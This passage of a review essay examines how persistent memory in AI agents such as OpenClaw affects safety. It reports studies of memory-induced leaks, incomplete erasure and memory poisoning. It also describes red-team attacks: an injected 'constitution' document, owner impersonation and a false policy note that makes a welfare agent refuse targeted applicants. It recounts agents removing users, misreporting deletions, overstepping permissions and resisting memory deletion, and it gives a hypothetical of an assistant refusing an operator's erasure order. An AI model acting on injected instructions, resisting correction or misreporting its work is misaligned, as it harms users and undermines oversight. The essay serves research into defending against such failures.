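They counted a violation as memory-induced only if a judge model found the reply unsafe, the copy without memory gave a safe reply, and the unsafe content matched a retrieved passage. The measure is

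q(ℓ) = (probes with a memory-induced violation after ℓ interactions) / 40.

Violations included leaking private information, contradicting established facts and making promises the assistant had no authority to make.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs in three settings: a medical practice and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 invented messages, and real Enron mailboxes. In most designs, q rose as the store grew. In the two invented settings, q reached 0.3 to 0.5 for four designs that search widely through old material. It mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a short-term memory, which keeps only the most recent messages. On the Enron mailboxes, q was lower but followed the same trend.

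The chance that a retrieval memory contains something misleading grows as it stores more interactions. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is similar enough to a given request to mislead the model. The chance that the store contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, after 200 interactions and about 86 per cent after 2,000. If the memory holds only the last ten interactions, the chance stays at about 1 per cent however long the assistant is used.

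Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested whether the rise came from the order of events, for instance because early messages affected how the system filed later ones. They kept the probes and the number of interactions the same, but shuffled first blocks of 50 interactions and then every interaction separately. Rates still rose with both shuffles, though MemTree, a design that files memories in a tree of summaries, had much lower rates after the full shuffle. The researchers conclude that the accumulated content is the main cause and that order matters more for some designs than for others.

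They also blame summaries, which can create claims that no original message contained. In one of their examples, one email promised an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promised a colleague £25,000. The system summarized these as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant told her she would get £20,000. Their comparison of designs supports this explanation less strongly than the one about wide searches. They rated each design from 0 to 1 by how often its searches return summaries. Long-Term Memory scored 0 and Generative Agents only 0.15, yet both are among the four designs with the largest increases.

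The rates do not estimate how often a working assistant would fail, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the probes from harmless requests that had already caused at least one design to fail in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of replies, it missed no memory-induced violations, but human review confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations it had labelled as memory-induced.

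Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes cannot produce a trend because they raise all the rates equally, but their own figures leave some room for doubt. Among replies that the human check found safe, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of those written without memory and 16.5 per cent of those written with it. False alarms might also become more common as the memory grows.

A further experiment tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agents that keep their memory in plain text files, on 20 software jobs. It needed no judge, because the researchers planted made-up credentials in the agents' files and had a program search everything the agents produced for those credentials. In each job, the agent had earlier saved a note on how to do some routine work, and following the note exposed the credentials. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes from unrelated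 jobs. In all seven combinations of model and agent, the credentials leaked more often as the notes piled up. The numbers are small, with GPT-5.4 reaching 10 per cent (two jobs) in OpenClaw and 30 per cent (six jobs) in SecLaw. The extra notes also dealt with configurations and services, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of reading many routine notes on similar subjects. But it makes it much less likely that an overstrict judge explains the whole trend.

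### Tallam's ratchet experiment

Some agents load a file that describes their character and manner before every reply. Suppose an operator changes the file, lets the agent work under the new description for a while, and then restores the old one. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) asks whether the agent's old behaviour returns too. Tallam calls the danger a ratchet, because memories saved under the changed description may remain after the file is restored.

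The original description asked for careful answers that admit uncertainty, and the edited one asked for short, decisive answers with few caveats. GPT-4.1-mini then answered five workplace questions, such as whether to release a software fix that had only been tested quickly. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the style requested in the edited description.

| Condition | Description in force | Memories | Score for the edited manner |
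| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Saved during training conversations | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The ratio compares what was left after the restoration with the whole change:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68.

A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the description brought the old manner back completely, and a ratio of 1 that it had no effect. The ratio describes the average score for one trait on a seven-point scale. Tallam calls the experiment a "narrow proof-of-concept". One model wrote the replies and a related model judged them.

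The result is less surprising because an agent that kept its answers short after the restoration was doing what its users had asked. The training conversations consisted of users asking for speed, and one user asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness" for their team.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with an agent that had the original description throughout and received the same user requests. If that agent also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect, and the result would show only that saved requests influence later answers. If it scored 3, the edit would have had a lasting effect, perhaps by changing what the agent chose to save.

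Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. The memory was now a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to manner, and Tallam replaced the judge with a measure of how far each reply's embedding was from that of the control reply. The ratios of 0.78 and 0.80 were higher than before, but they don't strengthen the case for a ratchet. Because the 50 entries were fixed in advance, the "reverted" model received the original description plus entries that would have been the same if nobody had ever edited the description. Its distance from the control can only reflect the effect of adding 50 entries to the prompt.

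That effect was large. GPT-4o-mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 in the reverted one, perhaps because the brief entries set an example. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot's results could reflect either lingering behaviour or a general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger study in which some runs restore the description and also clear the memory. Tallam notes that those runs must match the control by construction, because the model is stateless and would receive the same input. A complete reset of such a system therefore works, but it is difficult to make the reset complete without losing too much.

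### Erasing a record but not its summary

Users more often want to erase one thing than everything. Chen and colleagues tested this with the same kind of planted codes, in 50 conversation histories. Each code was a random string such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in a sentence that called it the user's private session token. The software deleted the code in different ways, and the researchers then tried again to extract it. With a store of key facts, they recovered these shares of the codes:

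| What the software cleaned | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The original records | 21% | 22% |
| The original records and the summaries | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the original records made no difference, because about a fifth of the codes had already been copied into summaries. Also cleaning the summaries solved the problem, whether the software rewrote them from the cleaned records, removed the codes or replaced the codes with redaction marks.

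The 20 per cent figure therefore shows how often a summary happened to preserve a meaningless string. Many real secrets will be preserved more often, because a summary is more likely to keep a diagnosis than a session token. In Chen and colleagues' tests of ordinary recall with Gemma 3, one-sentence summaries reduced recall of exact strings from 40 to 32 per cent, but recall of facts that could be paraphrased fell only from 44 to 43 per cent.

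The zeros are also less reassuring than they look, because the software knew exactly which string to remove and nobody could guess a missing code from the surrounding conversation. But a person can often work out a missing diagnosis from a pharmacy receipt and a few appointments.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) invented 456 secrets of this sort and spread the evidence for them through long conversations, averaging 2,893 messages each. One secret is that a company has hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. Ordinary messages separately reveal that the company hired the firm, who owns it, whom the owner is married to and what job the husband has. Each of these four links appears in two messages, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to put the secret together. To make the assistant forget it, somebody has to delete both messages for at least one link.

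The researchers first deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything the system had derived from that message. They then gave a model the surviving records related to the secret and asked it a multiple-choice question. Across five memory designs and four models, the model still identified between 85 and 99 per cent of the secrets. Next, they had a language model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 returned by a search. Between 39 and 76 per cent of the secrets were still recoverable. In the case of the financial officer's wife, this second step deleted two of the right messages, but they supported different links, so every link still had one message supporting it.

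Asking the assistant is a poor way to check whether it has forgotten a secret. In the simplest design, which stores each message word for word, the assistant found the secret through its own search in only 8 to 11 per cent of cases after the clean-up. When the researchers gave it the surviving evidence directly, it found the secret in 41 to 46 per cent of cases. A user who asked would usually conclude that the secret was gone, even though a differently worded question could still bring up the right records.

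Zhang and colleagues planted the evidence so that each secret would be recoverable, so their results don't show how often real conversations contain such evidence. A more thorough clean-up would also work better. Choosing the ten deletions from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered recovery by 12 to 24 points.

### DeChant's rules for memory

Before any of these studies appeared, Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, proposed rules for agents that remember their own past. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, recommends that

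- people can read and interpret the memories;
- users can add and delete them;
- the memories are in a form that people can detach from the rest of the system;
- the agent itself cannot edit them.

DeChant's case for keeping memory under control starts from what an agent can find on the internet. An agent that can browse the web can look up almost any public fact or skill, even one that its developers left out of its training, but it cannot look up its own history there. If that history sits in a store that people control, it is the easiest kind of information to keep from the agent. The store can also help people supervise the agent because it records what the agent has done.

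The experiments most clearly support the rule about detaching memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues could disconnect an assistant's memory store, so they could compare the assistant with and without it. Chen and colleagues could clean the summaries because these were text outside the model. Both tasks would have been much harder if the same information had gone into the model's weights, and DeChant notes that methods for removing information from weights are not yet reliable.

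Being able to read memories is of limited help. The note about the first patient's diabetes is readable, accurate and useful, and it does harm only when it turns up in another patient's reply, so a reviewer who read every entry would find nothing to remove. In *MemCut*, no single piece of evidence gave a secret away. Reviewers would also have to see which entries the software retrieves together, and for whom.

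The right to delete a record has to cover anything the system made from it. Each summary therefore needs a list of the records it came from, so that the software can rewrite it when the user deletes one. *MemCut* shows that a secret may still be recoverable after this. No simple rule will fix that, because a user who asks an assistant to forget an affair probably doesn't want it to forget every restaurant booking from the same month.

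DeChant argues that agents should not be allowed to edit their memories because they might falsify them. If an agent's reward depends on a report that it writes from memory, changing the record may be easier than doing better work. None of the experiments tested whether agents do this, and the rule would not have prevented their results, because the harmful memories were mostly accurate and no agent had altered them to gain anything.

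DeChant accepts that an agent has to shape a memory when it first forms it, but says the agent should not change it afterwards. Most current systems would break this rule. MemoryBank, one of the designs in the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, replaces old events with summaries, and Memory-R1 trains a model to change and delete entries. DeChant also acknowledges some tension with the rule that users can make changes. Many users will do so by telling the assistant to forget something, and then the agent does the editing.

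Agents are not very good at cleaning up harmful memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had agents clean up memory stores that contained harmful entries. Across 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model, the agents removed or neutralized the harmful content and kept all the required good memories in 56 per cent of cases.

A workable compromise is to keep an original log that the assistant cannot change, and to generate every summary from that log so that software can rebuild it. The user could then delete a log entry through an ordinary settings page. The log would have to be closed to ordinary retrieval, because letting the assistant search it would bring back the leaks that summaries reduce.

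### What a reset has to cover

A single reset could restore the whole state of Armstrong's oracle because all of it was in one machine. An assistant with retrieval memory stores the same information in several places, so people may erase one copy and overlook the others.

| What people erase or restore | What can still influence the answers |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's self-description | Memories saved in the meantime |
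| An original record | Summaries made from it |
| A record and everything made from it | Other records that imply the same fact |
| The whole store and every changed instruction | Nothing in the assistant, though users may still have copies of its old answers |

The last row describes the only complete reset, which erases the useful memories too. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. An agent had to name a new button on a web page, but its store contained the wrong name in three places: the evidence, an observation drawn from it and a short saved answer. A full reset removed all three errors but also removed context the agent needed, and the agent gave a different wrong answer. The paper reports that the agent answered correctly when software deleted only the faulty memories and regenerated what depended on them. This is a single case,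 but it shows the value of recording where each memory came from.

Operators could instead restore a dated copy of the store, as in Drexler's checkpoint and restart. This removes later summaries along with later records, without anyone having to find them. But it also removes good notes, and a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. If a bad note enters the store in March and someone finds it in June, restoring the February copy erases three months of good notes, unless the operators can replay those months without the bad one.

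Memories could also be made to expire. The low, flat rates for short-term memory in the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that this would help. But expiry fails if summaries count as new. Suppose the software deletes anything older than 30 days and merges its notes into a fresh summary every fortnight. A remark from January could then pass from one summary to the next all year, because each summary would be replaced before it was 30 days old. To prevent this, the software would have to date a summary by its oldest source.

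Filtering memories at retrieval avoids deleting anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved passages before the model replies. It caught 97 per cent of the memory-induced violations in the medical setting and 98 per cent in the university one. The assistant could then drop the suspicious passages or answer without memory. Their reported scores imply that roughly half of the monitor's alarms were false in the medical setting, and more than half in the university one. False alarms would be tolerable if they only made answers less personal, but more serious if they led the assistant to ignore a patient's recorded allergy.

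### Altered behaviour without a lasting aim

These studies show that stored text changes what an assistant does, sometimes for the worse and in ways that a partial reset does not undo. They do not show that the assistant has unified agency. For example, it serves no aim by putting one patient's details in another's email. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also froze the store during each test, so the assistant could not carry anything from one probe to the next. Chen and colleagues measured only what people could extract from the assistant, which is not evidence about its aims.

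Tallam's first experiment comes closest, because the assistant's brevity appeared in five different tasks after the instruction that introduced it was gone. But brevity is a style of work, and users had asked for it. A temporary employee who read the same requests in a handover file would probably write more briefly too.

Memory also does not reliably keep an agent in character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which software gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 its persona only on the first turn. On later turns, the agent still had its memory of being that persona but stopped speaking as it. The record of past behaviour did not make up for the missing description, although Tallam's saved requests had overridden a description that was present. Stored instructions may influence an agent more than stored examples of how it used to talk,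 but neither experiment compared the two directly.

Retrieval memory also doesn't change the weight w that training put on future episodes. A saved line such as "keep this customer with us" could still supply an aim, but the assistant would act on it only when the search retrieved it. If a plan needs ten sessions in a row and the search finds the relevant note 80 per cent of the time, the assistant will have the note in all ten only 11 per cent of the time. If the note were in a file that loads at the start of every session, the assistant would have it in all ten.

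## OpenClaw: a language model given files, a schedule and messaging

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. The owner chooses a language model, and a program called the Gateway connects it to files, tools, a scheduler and messaging services such as Discord. OpenClaw loads its main notes at the start of a session. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this setup as turning stateless outputs into "persistent, goal-oriented" agents. The persistence is in files and databases. Whether the goals also persist depends on what those files contain and who can change them.

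### One run from start to finish

Something outside the model starts every run, whether a message from the owner, an incoming email, a signal from another program or a scheduled job. As OpenClaw explains in *How automations work*, the scheduler runs in the Gateway, "not inside the model", and keeps its jobs in a database so that they survive a restart. A new installation has one job already switched on, the "Proactive check", which normally starts the agent every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. That allows up to 48 runs a day that nobody requests individually.

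The Gateway then assembles the prompt. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files that load in every session. AGENTS.md contains the operating instructions, SOUL.md the personality, IDENTITY.md the agent's name and USER.md the owner's preferences. MEMORY.md, a summary of lasting facts and decisions, should load only in private sessions with the owner, so that strangers in a group chat don't see it. The model can also search older daily notes. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* from July 2026 includes the lines "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity."

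The model's reply can be a message or a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page or running a command. The Gateway carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. If nothing needs the owner's attention, the model returns a code word and the Gateway sends no message.

During the run, the model can write to its files with the same tools. The default instructions are to record events and decisions in the day's notes, to move whatever is worth keeping into MEMORY.md every few days, and to add lessons to AGENTS.md. The model may therefore rewrite its own operating instructions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code, found that the Gateway controls which files go into the prompt but the model can write their contents.

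What the next run inherits depends on the kind of session. OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks* lists four kinds for scheduled jobs:

| Session | Conversation that the run inherits |
| --- | --- |
| Main | The agent's continuing main conversation |
| Isolated | None |
| Current | Limited context from the conversation in which the owner set up the job |
| Custom | Whatever earlier runs left in the same named session |

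Even an isolated run is not stateless, because it still loads AGENTS.md and any private notes attached to the job.

### How a fixed model comes to act without being asked

Suppose that on Monday an owner asks the agent to get a quote from a plumber. The agent emails the plumber and saves a note, "quote requested; chase on Wednesday if no reply". At the first check on Wednesday, the Gateway sends the model the same request as on any other morning. The model reads the note, finds no reply in the inbox and drafts a reminder. Under the default instructions it has to ask before sending an email, so it messages the owner. Once the owner agrees, it sends the reminder and adds "chased on Wednesday" to the note. At the next run, half an hour later, the model reads the note and does nothing.

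The model is the same function f throughout, and none of its calls lasts from Monday to Wednesday. Without the scheduler, the note would have no effect until the owner next wrote to the agent. The note is also necessary, because otherwise the scheduler would start the model with no information that the quote was overdue.

The record of the reminder matters too, because without it the agent might remind the plumber again every half hour. Researchers had a similar problem when they told an OpenClaw agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered until they restricted it to unread ones. The mail server's "unread" label then served as the record of which messages still needed attention.

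The owner could avoid Wednesday's question by writing a standing order. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes standing orders as giving an agent "permanent operating authority" for defined kinds of work. The owner writes them in a workspace file, usually AGENTS.md, and the Gateway puts them into every session. If the owner added the line "chase tradesmen without asking", that one approval would cover every future reminder.

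A standing order is only text, however, so adding or deleting one does not change whether the agent has an email account. The agent's tools and passwords limit what it can do, and the text affects what it does within those limits. Since the model can normally edit AGENTS.md, a mistake in one run could extend the agent's apparent authority in all later runs. An owner who wants the standing orders to stay as written can make that file read-only.

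OpenClaw's developers have moved towards more explicit permission for scheduled work. In the August 2026 version, they removed an experimental feature that inferred follow-ups from conversations and delivered them without a request. Now, if an owner repeatedly asks for the same job, the agent is supposed to offer to schedule it, state the plan in plain words and wait for confirmation. The developers call this "model guidance", so it relies partly on the model following its prompt, although owners can also set tool policies that require approval.

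### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them misbehave, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos*. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage, a Discord connection and an email account. Unlike agents on OpenClaw's default settings, they had unrestricted access to the command line. The researchers also let people other than the owner talk to the agents directly, against OpenClaw's advice.

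Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, most of them failures, and five further attempts in which the agents did better than expected. They set out to show that certain failures can happen, so the study does not measure how common those failures are.

In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher later edited the document to add harmful instructions. When reminded to follow the constitution, Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked, so the document could influence that agent too.

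A single stateless call could have gone wrong similarly if the researcher had put the same instructions in the prompt. But the linked document let the researcher change the rules after Ash had accepted them, and Ash's own notes may have made the rules look legitimate. The researcher had to remind Ash to consult the document, so memory did not start the harmful actions. Removing people also required standing access to the server, and a stateless model without that access could only have recommended the removals.

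In another case, an outsider posed as Ash's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no access to that conversation or its suspicions, and it accepted the claim. The outsider then got Ash to delete its memory and personality files and hand over administrative control.

This deception worked because too little information passed between sessions. A stateless call would be at least as easy to fool, since it has no earlier conversation to compare with the current one. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, which would make the agent safer by giving it more memory. The damage, however, required stored files and permission to change them. A deceived stateless model would have had no memory to delete, and its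 next call would have been unaffected.

In a third case, which involved very little deception, a researcher asked Ash to keep recording the time in a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs, neither of which had a stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete.

A single stateless call with access to the command line could have done the same. Once started, such programs run without the model or its notes. Erasing Ash's memory would have left both programs running and might have removed the record of why they were there. To stop them, someone would have to check what the computer was running rather than the agent's memory. Current versions of OpenClaw make this easier for scheduled jobs by listing any commands that are still running when an isolated run ends.

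The researchers also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour, then ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Two stateless models could have had a similar exchange, because each message triggered the next call and provided its input.

### What agent frameworks check before saving a memory

The constitution reached Ash's later sessions because nothing checked the link before Ash saved it. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, examined whether three frameworks for building agents provide such checks. They did not include OpenClaw. They looked at LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and scored each on six safeguards:

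- a policy check between planning an action and carrying it out;
- limits on which tools each session may use;
- a check on everything that goes into long-term memory;
- checks wherever data passes from one stage to the next;
- proof of who sent each message between agents;
- automatic monitoring for unusual behaviour.

This gives 18 combinations of framework and safeguard. None had the safeguard on by default. In ten, developers could set up at least a partial version, and in the other eight it was missing. All three frameworks lacked the check on memory, but the stated reason for the OpenAI kit was that it had no built-in memory, which is different from having a memory that accepts anything. The audit examined whether each mechanism existed and did not test how well it worked.

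Hossain and colleagues then built a simulated agent with LangChain to decide welfare claims. After it had processed about ten of 40 claims, they added a false policy note to its memory, telling it to refuse poorer applicants from one region. With both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, the agent after that refused every eligible applicant the note targeted. Its overall accuracy fell only from 100 to 87.5 per cent, or five wrong decisions in 40.

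This is the clearest case here of stored state turning one failure into many. Without memory, the model would have been just as easily misled, but the same note could have affected only the claim it arrived with.

The harm was also hard to see from overall accuracy. In a test with a more complicated policy and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overall accuracy fell from 100 to 92.5 per cent, while wrongful refusals in the targeted region rose from zero to 75 per cent. A supervisor who watched only the overall figure might have attributed the drop to a few difficult claims.

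A simple program that checked each note's source, format and wording before saving it eliminated the targeted errors in most of the tests, including all those with the two-condition policy. The check took a small fraction of a millisecond, so running time is not a good reason to leave it out. But the program looked for known patterns of attack, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could get past it. They also present a theorem: if one mechanism rejects every harmful memory and another blocks every forbidden action, a single attempt to corrupt the memory cannot cause a lasting violation. This follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the difficult part is building a check that recognises every harmful memory.

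The results do not automatically apply to OpenClaw, which *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) classes as a persistent, general-purpose agent, distinct from the toolkits that developers build into their own products. But it has a similar weak point. As *ASTELD* (2026) explains, OpenClaw loads its personality and memory files as plain text, so anyone who can change them can change the agent's later behavior. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes having software label, quarantine or expire new memories before the agent relies on them.

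A quarantine would give the owner time to catch a false note before it had any effect. Deleting the note later may not be enough. If it contains the wrong bank details for a supplier, removing it in June will not recover a payment the agent made in April. *ClawMMU* (2026), which argues that systems should protect memory without relying on each application to do so, lists actions taken before a revocation as an unsolved problem.

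### What owners can see and undo

Plain files also make these agents unusually easy to inspect. An OpenClaw owner can open AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md in an ordinary text editor, correct a sentence, or copy or delete the folder. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private Git repository, which lets the owner see what changed between two dates and restore an earlier version. Shapira and colleagues published a timeline of every edit that Ash made to its instruction and memory files.

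Owners can also stop the schedule by disabling or deleting the Proactive check, which OpenClaw will not recreate when it restarts. The Stop button cancels an isolated run in progress, but a recurring job will start again at its next scheduled time unless the owner disables it.

However, OpenClaw keeps conversation transcripts, scheduled jobs and passwords outside the workspace folder, so restoring the folder leaves them unchanged. A similar problem arose when a researcher demanded that Ash delete people's names from its memory. Ash removed them from its files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the current conversation. Another researcher soon noticed that Ash still had access to one of them.

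The agent's tools can also reach files on the computer outside the workspace folder unless the owner turns on isolation. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warned in May 2026 that the folder is "not a hard sandbox".

Many of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* came more from excessive permissions than from memory. In one, a researcher who was not the owner asked the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, but it had permission to erase its whole local email setup, and it eventually did so after the researcher approved. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still on the provider's server. A stateless model with the same permissions could have erased the setup in one call. A tool for deleting single emails and a rule that only the owner can approve destructive actions would have protected the owner much better than wiping Ash's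 memory.

Hossain and colleagues' tests support this too. All 100 of their attempts to misuse an agent's tools succeeded without a permission check and failed with one. But the agent that refused welfare claims stayed within its permissions, since deciding claims was its job. Tighter permissions limit the kinds of harm an agent can do, but checks on memory are needed to stop it from misusing the powers it needs.

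### How much unified agency?

OpenClaw has several features that contribute to unified agency. It loads the same instructions in every session, can carry unfinished work forward in notes, and has a scheduler that gives it chances to continue that work. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents of this kind as persistent entities that no longer exist for just one task, but adds that their ability to save skills and adapt between runs does not yet amount to general self-evolution.

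The agents in the February study nevertheless rarely used the scheduler to pursue a goal unless their owners told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. Shapira and colleagues found this surprising, because an agent could easily have written itself a list of steps and worked through it at successive checks. The agents may have behaved this way partly because scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, and memory between sessions was unreliable throughout.

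The agents also didn't consistently serve one person's aims. Shapira and colleagues write that they tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". After a warning from another agent, an agent called Mira announced that it would no longer carry out a certain kind of request. The researchers found no lasting entry about this in its memory files, so a later session might well have complied again. The agent Flux once mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and took about six minutes to sort this out.

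The best evidence for a lasting aim, which appears to be self-preservation, comes from Ash's argument with the researcher who wanted the names deleted. Ash gave in to one demand after another and even agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. It said it could not accept forgiveness if this meant ceasing to exist "as a coherent agent", and it kept to this position under pressure from several parties.

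A few days later, however, the same agent that had protected its memory from the first researcher deleted that file and others when somebody it believed to be its owner apparently ordered it to. Ash had also promised to leave the server, but dropped that promise as soon as its real owner told it to stay. This behavior fits a general tendency to obey the owner better than a stable drive to survive, although two episodes are too few to establish which explanation is right.

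These agents were persistent systems with weak and easily redirected aims. That offers only limited reassurance about later agents, because more reliable schedulers, better memory and stronger models would all make it easier for them to hold to an aim. The aim may take only one line, like the travel service's "keep this customer with us", and the Gateway would load that line from AGENTS.md into every session, whatever the job.

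## Does lasting knowledge make a lasting agent? Herd and Drexler

An OpenClaw agent can take on a lasting aim from one line in a file. Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025) that an agent could also develop an aim nobody wrote down, just by learning and remembering things. Drexler argued nearly the opposite in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025). He expects AI systems to accumulate knowledge and skills without becoming lasting agents that look after themselves.

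### The worker who cannot learn

Herd begins by asking who would hire a person with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare condition that prevents people from forming new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But even data entry has typical mistakes, and a supervisor who said "watch that these two fields aren't reversed" would have to say it again the next day. The supervisor could instead write longer and longer instructions. Agent developers were already doing this, and Herd reports hearing that it was as maddening as supervising the amnesiac would be.

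Memory also lets an agent avoid solving the same problem twice. Suppose that working out how to file a certain form takes 20 minutes of computing and succeeds four times in five. Over 50 forms, an agent without memory spends 1,000 minutes and gets about ten forms wrong. An agent that saves the method as soon as it works spends about 25 minutes in total.

Herd concluded that developers would add memory by managing the text in the model's context, by retrieval, or by further training the weights on new information. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that decided what to learn, which he attributed to the agents' general incompetence. OpenClaw's default instructions now let the model decide much of what to learn, so this part of his argument has held up well.

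### How a belief can change an aim

Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder the reports go in, only helps it do the same things better. Herd is concerned with beliefs that change what the agent treats as important. He gives the analogy of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may already have cared about animals, but the new fact changed what caring about them required.

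In Herd's AI example, an agent concludes that "LLM agents are a type of person" and saves the conclusion. It was trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, so it now applies those values to other LLM agents.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose an operator asks an assistant to erase an old agent that nobody uses. The assistant weighs the benefit to people against the harm to people. Erasing the agent is worth 5 points to the operator and would cost the agent 8 points, if agents count. Let b be the probability the assistant gives to their counting. The score for erasing is

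5 − 8b,

which is positive as long as b is below 0.625. If the assistant's notes from 20 sessions raise b from 0.1 to 0.7, the score falls from 4.2 to −0.6 and the assistant starts to refuse. Its weights are the same as before, and so is its rule for weighing benefit and harm.

This change does not require a reward that extends to later episodes or a wish to survive. A developer who tested the model with an empty store would also miss the change, because b would still be 0.1.

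How often such a belief affects behaviour depends on where the system stores it. Gwern commented on Herd's post that ChatGPT seemed to recall something from another session either completely or not at all. He took this as a sign that the product retrieves passages rather than retraining the model for each user. An assistant of this kind might protect old agents when its search found the note and erase them otherwise.

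Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, compared retrieval with a method that writes a few selected items into a small set of adjustable parameters. Han cleared the model's working context, left the retrieval index in place, and tested whether the model still acted on an earlier goal after many distracting events. With two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, retrieval did best on short facts, with 96 to 97 per cent accuracy. Writing to parameters did best on keeping to a goal and recovering it, with scores between 0.81 and 0.90. It needed only two or three writes per 200 events. The pattern did not carry over cleanly to the larger Mistral-7B, and all three models are far weaker than current ones.

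Han's results suggest that a system can retain facts well without retaining goals well, which helps Drexler's case. They also suggest that Herd's worry applies more strongly to systems that keep learning by updating their weights than to the retrieval products now on sale.

### Values that settle

Herd also thinks an agent with memory might reflect on its beliefs and values, notice where they conflict, and gradually make them consistent. He calls this "value crystallization". It could end in reflective stability, where further reflection no longer changes the agent's values. He doesn't claim to know what those values would be. They might depend heavily on the order of the agent's early experiences, or developers might be able to predict them from the model's starting point.

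A simple model of precedent shows how either could happen. Suppose an assistant often has to choose between being frank and being tactful, and its store starts with one note in favour of each. In every session it picks a note at random, follows it, and saves another of the same kind. The share of frank notes will settle, because each new note makes less difference as the store grows, but nobody can predict where. After 100 sessions, every number of frank choices from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so two copies of one model could end up with very different but equally stable characters.

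Now suppose that in half the sessions the assistant ignores its notes and follows its training, which favours frankness 70 per cent of the time. If s is the share of frank notes, the chance of a frank choice is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5s.

This equals s only when s is 0.7, and in the long run the share moves towards 70 per cent whatever happened in the early sessions. Neither version includes the reflection Herd has in mind, which might lead the assistant to settle the conflict completely in favour of one side. But developers could use the same idea as a test, by giving many copies of an assistant similar work and checking whether their values end up alike. Herd suggests running experiments on belief and value change in simple text-based worlds, where even incompetent agents would be good enough.

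Crystallization could make an agent safer if the agent settled on good values. In the comments, Herd says it might be fairly easy for a team to give an agent human-compatible goals before its values crystallize, or it might be "dreadfully hard, effectively impossible". He doesn't think abstract arguments can settle which.

His evidence that any of this has begun is thin. He mentions the "Nova" phenomenon, in which chatbots claim to be self-aware and to want to survive, and repeats speculation that ChatGPT's memory encourages it. He says he had not looked closely into the reports.

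### What training selects for

Drexler thinks people expect intelligent machines to want things because every intelligence they have met is a product of evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and animals that die before breeding leave no descendants, so every mental ability in animals developed in creatures that had also evolved to survive.

As Drexler describes machine learning, training keeps parameter values that reduce errors on the training tasks, and developers keep network designs, methods and data that produce useful systems. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. He therefore expects what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one.

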